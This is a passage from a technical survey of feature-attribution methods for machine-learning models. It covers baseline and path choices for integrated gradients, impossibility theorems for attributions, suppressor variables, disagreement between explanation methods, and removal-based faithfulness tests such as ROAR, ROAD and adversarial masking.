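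The results for Guided IG are similar. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the pixels people had marked as the object from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet with an Inception network and a black baseline, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.655 and Guided IG scored 0.712. Averaging ordinary integrated gradients over two random baselines raised its score to 0.689, more than half of the gain from Guided IG.

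The Guided IG paper also reports a test that does not depend on human labels. It computes attributions around closed loops, from an image through two random points and back again, and argues that every pixel's true score for the whole loop is zero. Guided IG's squared error was about a quarter to a fifth of the straight-line path's. However, Guided IG chooses its path to keep attributions small, so its scores would tend to be closer to zero even if it were no more faithful.

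### Separating the baseline from the path

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, try to separate the effect of changing the path from the effect of changing the baseline. They describe any path as a straight line plus a deviation from it. The deviation only moves credit between features that interact, whereas a new baseline changes the total credit to be divided among the features.

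They tested fifteen methods on correctly classified photographs from three datasets: 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs, and 1,020 of flowers. The classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. Of the nine measures, five test faithfulness by altering pixels, three test whether the map finds the object, and one tests whether the map changes when the user asks about a different class. The table gives averages for four of them.

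| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on the object (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.840 | 0.530 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
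| Straight line, one Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| Straight lines, 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

A Gaussian baseline is an image of normally distributed noise centred on mid-grey, with values clipped to the range from black to white. Averaging over 16 of them gave the best result on seven of the nine measures and the second best on the other two, but takes 16 times as much computation as the black baseline. A single Gaussian baseline takes the same computation as black and gives about four fifths of the improvement in deletion, but only about two fifths of the improvement in insertion.

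Kavak and Wachinger then removed parts of two generative methods step by step. One method uses a diffusion model, and the other uses PixelDiT, whose paths are straighter. They first replaced the curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. Next, they gave each photograph the noise image that belonged to a different photograph. Finally, they discarded the generative model and drew fresh noise.

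| Version | Diffusion: deletion | Diffusion: insertion | PixelDiT: deletion | PixelDiT: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line, same noise image | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.137 | 0.333 |
| Straight line, another photograph's noise image | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| Straight line, fresh noise | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.127 | 0.347 |

For the diffusion model, straightening the path significantly improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For PixelDiT, it improved results in 10, worsened them in 13 and made no detectable difference in 25. The PixelDiT curves were consistently better on one measure, whether higher-scoring groups of pixels have larger effects, but they gave no general gain to justify running a large generative model. Matching each photograph with its own noise image, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed,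 did not help either, and breaking the match improved the deletion score in all 12 settings.

Some earlier claims for generative paths look weaker as a result. Kavak and Wachinger point out that one such method, DiffIG, steers its paths with a network trained to predict the same insertion-minus-deletion gap used to evaluate it, but that it kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off. Another, DDPath, averages gradients without multiplying them by the size of each step, so for the model f(x) = x, going from 0 to 0.5, it returns 1 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues had claimed only that their paths gave more stable attributions and competitive deletion scores, not that they were better on every measure.

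Kavak and Wachinger also conclude that "path design is overrated", but their data don't fully support this. They tested a method that moves each pixel to its final value at its own random pace and averages over several such paths from one Gaussian baseline. With 16 paths it scored 0.099 on deletion and 0.417 on insertion, somewhat worse than 16 baselines with the same compute. But nine short paths, using about as much compute as one straight line, scored 0.114 and 0.398, better than the straight line's 0.127 and 0.347. They did not try nine baselines with equally few steps, so their results don't show whether a user limited to about 100 gradients should average over paths or baselines. Expected gradients, with nominally the same compute, also beat the single Gaussian baseline on insertion, though not on deletion.

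### Does a grey test favour a grey baseline?

The deletion and insertion tests in this study fill missing pixels with the mean colour of the dataset. Kavak and Wachinger chose this fill so that it would differ from the black baseline, but it is close to mid-grey, the centre of their own baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean red, green and blue values of ImageNet are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and mid-grey is 0.5 in each channel.

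A linear model shows why this could matter. Let the output be a − 2b, where a and b are pixels on a scale from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 1 (white), and take an image with a = 1 and b = −0.9. With a black baseline, the scores are 2 for a and −0.2 for b. With a mid-grey baseline, they are 1 and 1.8, and averaging over noise baselines centred on mid-grey gives the same scores. Which ranking is correct depends on how the test removes pixels. If the test turns them grey, removing b lowers the output most, which matches the grey baseline's ranking. If the test turns them black, removing a lowers the output most, which matches the black baseline's ranking.

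Real networks are not linear, so we can't tell from this how much of the improvement from 0.264 to 0.090 comes from the match. A plain grey baseline would have helped, but it was not among the fifteen methods. In the appendix by Kim and colleagues, switching the baseline from black to the mean colour was enough to raise integrated gradients from 0.156 to 0.272, without any added noise.

The Gaussian baselines also improved the two columns in the first table that do not involve the fill. The top-scoring pixel landed on the object more often, although that mainly measures plausibility. The maps for two different classes also became less similar. Random speckle can make two maps look different, but averaging over 16 baselines should reduce speckle, and the similarity still fell from 0.527 to 0.400. So the advantage over black is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The finding about curved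 paths is more secure, because the comparison between curved and straight versions used the same starting noise image and the same test.

Making Gaussian noise the default for every kind of image would still be a mistake, because Kavak and Wachinger tested only ordinary photographs. When Kapishnikov and colleagues tested a network that detects diabetic eye disease, replacing the black baseline with two random ones lowered the agreement of integrated gradients with the experts' markings from 0.833 to 0.791. Guided IG scored only 0.619 on those scans, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector. Its score rose to 0.863 when they forced its path to return to the straight line at 20 points.

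## What can attributions not tell us?

Integrated gradients reduces a feature's effect between the baseline and the input to a single number, which can be the same for very different models. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, two models with a single feature x can both give it an attribution of 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises with a slope of 3 until x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of 1 to just past x = 1.

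| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Raising x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, but x scores 1 in both. Another attribution method that satisfies completeness won't help, because it must also assign the whole change in output to x, the only feature.

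### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general version of this. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "a small increase in x raises the output" and "a small increase in x lowers it", and a rule that uses the attributions to choose between them. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and can include random choices.

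The rule's specificity is the probability that it chooses the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, measured on the model where the rule does worst. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second hypothesis with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can achieve a sum greater than 1.

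The rule has to treat f and g alike because both have a score of 1. If it is right about g 90% of the time, it is right about f only 10% of the time. The exact size of the score doesn't help either, because any score can occur with any slope at the input. Making the first half of g steeper, with a slope of 11 instead of 3, is enough to raise its score to 5.

The same construction also works with several features, because the attribution methods are linear. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then integrated gradients and SHAP (the most popular software for Shapley values) compute each feature's score from its function alone. We can then choose each feature's score and its slope at the input independently.

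The theorem needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave in any way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this, but linear models don't, and the sign of a linear model's slope follows from the score and the feature's change. Second, the baseline must lie outside the region in question. If the question is whether the output is higher at 1 than at a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the correct answer.

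Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and recourse, which means telling people how to change a decision. Suppose a lender's credit score rises by 3 points for each of an applicant's first two bank accounts and falls by 1 point for each account after that. An applicant with four accounts gets an attribution of +4 for them, relative to having none. A fifth account would lower the score by a point, but an adviser who saw the +4 might conclude that it would help. Finding spurious features requires knowing whether the model responds to a feature at all. In the plant example, water had an attribution of 1 at two litres, where more water did nothing.

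This is a worst-case result. It shows that any given rule fails on some models, but not that such models are common. If training produced functions like f far more often than functions like g, "a positive score means the output is rising" would be a decent rule of thumb. But users can't tell from the attribution alone which kind of model they have.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output, you run the model at both points and compare the results. Besides proving the theorem, they ran tests on eight datasets and concluded that repeatedly evaluating the model this way can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

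Broader questions take more model evaluations to answer, because a model can go wrong in just a small part of a region. If the output dips in 1% of the region, 300 evaluations at random points will miss the dip about 5% of the time. If it dips in only 0.5%, it takes about 600 evaluations to keep the chance of missing it at 5%.

The user also has to specify how large a change matters and which other features stay fixed. If those choices produce unrealistic inputs, the answers depend on extrapolation. I don't think this counts against the remedy, because anyone who acts on an attribution makes the same choices without stating them.

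### What escaping the theorem is worth

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly distinguishes them. Permutation importance isn't complete either, but it has no sign, so it couldn't distinguish a model that rises with x from one that falls with x. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method whose designers deliberately avoided both axioms because of the theorem.

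A method that fails one of the axioms can still have the same limitation. Guided IG is complete but not linear, because its path depends on the model, so the theorem does not formally apply to it. With a single feature, however, it still gives both f and g a score of 1.

The gradient's exemption is also less useful than it seems. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The user starts with a class of functions the model might belong to. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

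By this definition, gradients give no information if all we know is that the model is differentiable. Given any differentiable function that fits the prediction and any finite set of other inputs, we can bend the function very close to the explained input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its output at the other inputs. The gradient therefore rules out no possible outputs at those inputs. Limiting how fast the gradient can change would make it informative, but limiting its size would not.

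Suppose the gradient at x = 1 is 1 and can change by at most L per unit of x. The change in output from x = 1 to x = 1.1 is then at least 0.1 − 0.005·L. If L is 10, the output must rise by at least 0.05. If L is 30, it could fall by as much as 0.05. An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit on how fast its gradient can change.

Günther and colleagues similarly prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth is limited. They conclude that explanations should come with information about how stable the model is. Their standard is strict in that an explanation counts as uninformative if it makes some behaviour very unlikely without ruling it out. It is also lenient, since an explanation needs to restrict the model only in a tiny region around the input to count as informative.

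### Features that only cancel noise

The impossibility theorem concerns questions about the model, but attributions can also mislead people about the data, even when the model is simple and perfectly accurate. Suppose the target is a signal z, which is independent of the noise d, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. One sensor records x1 = z + d and another records only the noise, x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers the target exactly.

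The second sensor's reading is unrelated to the target, but the model needs it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional importance | 2 | 1 |
| Retraining importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The first two importance rows follow from the linear formula. The variance of x1 is 2 and that of x2 is 1, so shuffling gives importances of 4 and 2. If z and d are normally distributed, x2 has a variance of 0.5 among examples with the same x1, so its conditional importance is 1. A model retrained without x2 has an error of 0.5.

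Integrated gradients gives even odder results here. With a baseline of zeros, the two features get scores of 3 and −2 when z = 1 and d = 2. If d were 100, the scores would be 101 and −100, although the target and the prediction would still be 1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive such scores for a similar two-class problem. The gradient, permutation importance, integrated gradients and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. In the sensor example, if the second sensor recorded d/3, the model would have to be x1 − 3·x2.

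A few methods gave the suppressor a score of zero. One, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, as in the last row of the table. Wilming and colleagues point out that the successful methods all use the statistics of the data, including the correlations between features, instead of the model alone. But using these statistics isn't sufficient, since a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

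### Is a suppressor's score an error?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), another paper from Haufe's group, treats it as a fault and calls these methods "suppressor attributors". *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise counts the score of x2 as a false positive. Wilming and colleagues argue that when people hear that a feature is important, they assume it is related to the target. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

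A patient's sex could act as a suppressor. Suppose a blood marker for a disease is naturally higher in men, but the disease is equally common in both sexes. A good model will use sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees a high score for sex could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

The model uses the noise sensor even though the sensor is unrelated to the target. A broken sensor would ruin the model's predictions, and an engineer who removed it for being unrelated to the target would make the model worse. The score is therefore correct about the model's reliance on the sensor, but it would be wrong to read it as evidence that the sensor is related to the target.

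The proposed requirement would also mean that neither switch of the staircase lamp could count as important, even though together they determine whether the lamp is on. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and left interactions to future work.

For tabular data, it helps to report each feature's association with the target next to its importance. A feature with high importance but no association is probably a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the user can investigate which.

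### A watermark in every map

The distinction matters most when people use attributions to look for shortcuts, such as a photographer's watermark that a classifier uses to recognise horses. A watermark is a shortcut if it appears mostly on one class. If it is equally common in every class, the model may still use it, but only to correct for how it changes the image underneath.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, and in the third, it didn't appear. The table gives each network's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

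| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network's AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped indicating the class, so the network clearly relied on it. The attribution maps hardly reflected this and looked much like the output of an edge detector. For five methods, including integrated gradients and deconvolution, Clark and colleagues divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average score over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training data explained at most 3%.

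Some of this may come from how they used the methods. They took absolute values, so a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" can get the same map as one that subtracts it. The methods also attributed much less to the watermark when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels, as one would expect from integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Some attribution to the watermark was correct even for the network trained without watermarks, because adding them lowered its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85.

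Still, the experiment shows that a bright watermark in a map is poor evidence of a shortcut. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence. Measuring it required only running the network on different test images, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Why methods disagree

Because there are many ways to score a feature, users often get conflicting answers about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared between methods.

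The researchers then compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way. On COMPAS data with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank in less than 10% of the top 11 positions.

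On images, how well the methods agreed depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of these measures need careful interpretation. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a score of 0.75 would show little agreement beyond chance.

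The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This would happen even in a linear model, where the gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Krishna and colleagues also cite later work by Han and colleagues, which found that all six methods approximate the model with a linear function, but over different neighbourhoods and with different definitions of a good fit.

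Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking first that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and fill in missing values in the same way. If they don't, disagreement is no surprise. In the impossibility theorem, every complete method agrees about f and g, and none can tell the two apart. So the theorem doesn't prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey present it as a reason why they must.

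The same method can also rank features differently from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that repeated runs can produce similar scores overall and still put different features at the top, which matters because people mostly read the top of the list. Retraining the model caused more of this variation on small datasets, while randomness in SHAP caused more on large ones.

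### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for a COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. For another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

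Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, 12 of the 14. The researchers also chose example pairs that disagreed strongly, so the experiment shows how people react to disagreements but not how often they encounter them.

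Later studies have repeated the measurements on other kinds of data. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) measured disagreement between explanations of text summaries and tried to reduce it by explaining each text in segments. It also describes a 2022 study by Roy and colleagues that used some of the same measures to compare LIME and SHAP on models that predict software defects. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of practitioners, so the evidence on how people choose still comes from a few dozen volunteers.

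Agreement among several attribution methods is weak evidence that their explanations are right, because a developer can train a model to produce that agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks this way and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting the developer can adjust. Choosing the method with the best faithfulness score is more principled, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that those scores also conflict with one another.

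## Do removal tests show which attributions are faithful?

Most faithfulness scores come from removal tests. The tester hides the features that an attribution ranks highly and measures how much the model's output changes. If a map gives a dog's face the highest scores, hiding the face should lower the "dog" output more than hiding the grass.

The deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed takes three steps:

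1. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with black, grey or a blurred copy, a few at a time, and run the model after each replacement.
3. Average the class's probability over all the steps.

Suppose a tester removes the pixels of a dog photograph in four steps, starting with those a map ranks highest. With one map's ranking, the model's probability for "dog" after each step is 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.15. With another map's ranking, it is 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.425. A lower average is better, so the first map does better on this test. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better. Some testers also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the probability should stay high for as long as possible.

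Tests on text usually take a fixed number of top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the tester removes those words, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only them. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was painfully dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the probability is 0.50 without "painfully dull" and 0.90 with only those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.45 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). The two measures can conflict when a review contains two damning phrases, because either phrase may be sufficient alone, but removing one may not change the output.

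Correlation tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester removes random groups of features, adds up the scores in each group, and correlates these sums with the falls in output. Removing one feature at a time is simpler but fails on saturated models. For example, if a model computes min(a + b, 1) and both pixels are at 1, blacking out either pixel alone changes nothing. Integrated gradients gives each pixel 0.5, and the summed scores correlate perfectly with the falls once the tester also removes both pixels together.

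### A removed pixel still has a colour

All of these tests have to replace a removed feature with something, and the output may fall because the new input differs from the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation studies.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way got 63.5% right.

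The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information. The original network failed because it had not been trained on images like them, the same extrapolation problem that affects shuffled columns. Using the same replacement colour for every map doesn't cancel the effect, since a thousand scattered grey dots and one grey square of the same total area can disturb a network to different degrees.

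### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

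They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for each altered dataset. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. In that test, higher accuracy is better. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

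| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
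| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, except for guided backpropagation when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad was usually no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better.

However, the last column nearly reverses the order. When the networks saw only the top 10% of pixels, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation beat the random ranking, and VarGrad did much worse than random. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal test because results on this one fell in a narrow range, but that doesn't explain why the best methods on one test are the worst on the other.

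### The dataset or the model?

ROAR shares a limitation with the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, which is that the new network may use different pixels from the original. According to *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

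The ROAR paper includes a check on artificial data in which removal tests with and without retraining give different results. The data had 16 features that shared a common noise, and only four of them also carried a signal. After a linear model was fitted, the features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until the signal features started to go. The paper counts this as a success for ROAR. However, those 12 features are suppressor variables, which the fitted model uses to cancel the shared noise, so removing them does damage that model. The test without retraining correctly detected this reliance, while ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict just as well without them.

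Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map's ROAR score can improve even as the map loses all information about the model. In their example, the input is two random binary pixels and the target equals the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible score, because once that pixel is removed, no network can predict the target from the second. The map would get the same score even if the model being explained had learned to use only the second pixel.

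Like retraining importance, ROAR can miss regions that duplicate each other. Hooker and colleagues test several removal fractions partly because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal the duplicates.

### Why a good map can lose to random

The signs of the scores explain part of the poor results. Integrated gradients ranks pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so the most negative pixels remain after the top 90% are removed. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in their 2026 conference paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, that these pixels are often on the object. Suppose a patch of fur raises the "dog" logit by 1 but raises the logits of several other animals by 2. The patch lowers the probability of "dog" and gets a negative score, yet a new network can learn a lot from it. Hooker and colleagues found that ranking by squared scores, which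 ignores signs, made the basic methods slightly better than random but still far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the hole shows where it was, so the retrained network still answers correctly and the map scores badly. They also trained a network on the masks alone, which were black-and-white images showing which CIFAR-10 pixels a method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

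They express the leak as an equation:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class, M is the mask, and I is the information two variables share. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. A tester wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once we know the mask. The second term is the leak. The third is what the mask would add about the class if we already had the altered image. If every removed pixel is the same grey, the network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the leak. A random mask leaks nothing about the class, which gives the random ranking an advantage over any real method.

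Third, the score depends on whether the removed pixels are scattered or clumped. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps. Song and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, and a retrained network was still 62% accurate. When they instead removed a single, randomly placed rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 5%. That is as low as the accuracy for the best methods in the ROAR table, on a similar set of bird photographs, even though the rectangle was chosen without using any model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image.

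Clumping may also explain the reversal in the last column of that table. Accuracy falls more with a clumped selection than with a scattered one, whether the tester removes the selection or keeps only that selection, because a scattered selection leaves the network plenty of information in both cases.

### Keeping pixels and adjusting one layer

Cai and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels. To stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its last layer on the altered images, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run a removal test that ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. They score each method by the area between the two accuracy curves, so higher is better and a random ranking scores about zero.

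| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients now looks much better than it did under ROAR, except on Swin-T, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that positive and negative slopes may cancel along the straight path. For (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both features score zero, although setting either one alone to 0 would raise the output to 1. Adding noise moves the path off the straight line and avoids this.

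They expected integrated gradients to come first because of its theory, and they take its first place on the smaller networks as evidence for their test. This reasoning is close to circular. The test also fills the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which should favour it over methods that have no baseline.

### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues tried to stop the leak by making the gaps hard to detect. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

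They ranked eight versions of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings from different tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Tests compared | Removed pixels all one colour | Removed pixels filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
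| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a single colour replaced the removed pixels, the results depended on the order of removal. Of the four versions of integrated gradients, the one averaged over noisy copies ranked worst when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and best when the lowest-ranked were removed first. With the filled gaps, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining then hardly changed the rankings, so ROAD omits it, which cuts computing time to under 1% of ROAR's.

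The bias towards clumps can remain even when agreement improves. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), an earlier paper that proposes a rival method, found the same effect on a small scale. Its maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's under ROAR until smoothing them closed the gap.

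These results show that a higher score doesn't prove a method reveals more about the model. The blurred maps weren't necessarily worse, since blurring may sometimes make a map more useful by averaging out noise, as SmoothGrad does. A fairer comparison would blur every map equally, or include random blocks alongside random pixels as a control.

### Adversarial Information Masking

*AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces removed features with values chosen to mislead the model. It first makes an adversarial copy of each input by following the gradient of the loss for ten small steps. The allowed change is just large enough that the model does no better than chance on the full copy. The test then copies values from the adversarial copy into the original, in order of attribution. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when the highest-ranked features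 are replaced first than when the lowest-ranked are.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this with filling in zeros and with an extension of ROAD, on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of brain activity. The table shows which method did best under each replacement.

| Data | Adversarial values | Values from neighbours | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
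| Sound waves | Gradient, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute |
| Sound spectrograms | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by location | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, over time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient times input, absolute | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

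The adversarial test ranked a different method first from the other two tests in every row. Hsieh and colleagues give two reasons to prefer it. Random attributions generally scored closer to zero on it, as they should, and in 30 of 48 set-ups its ranking of methods changed least when the order of removal was reversed. They caution that consistency alone doesn't make a test unbiased.

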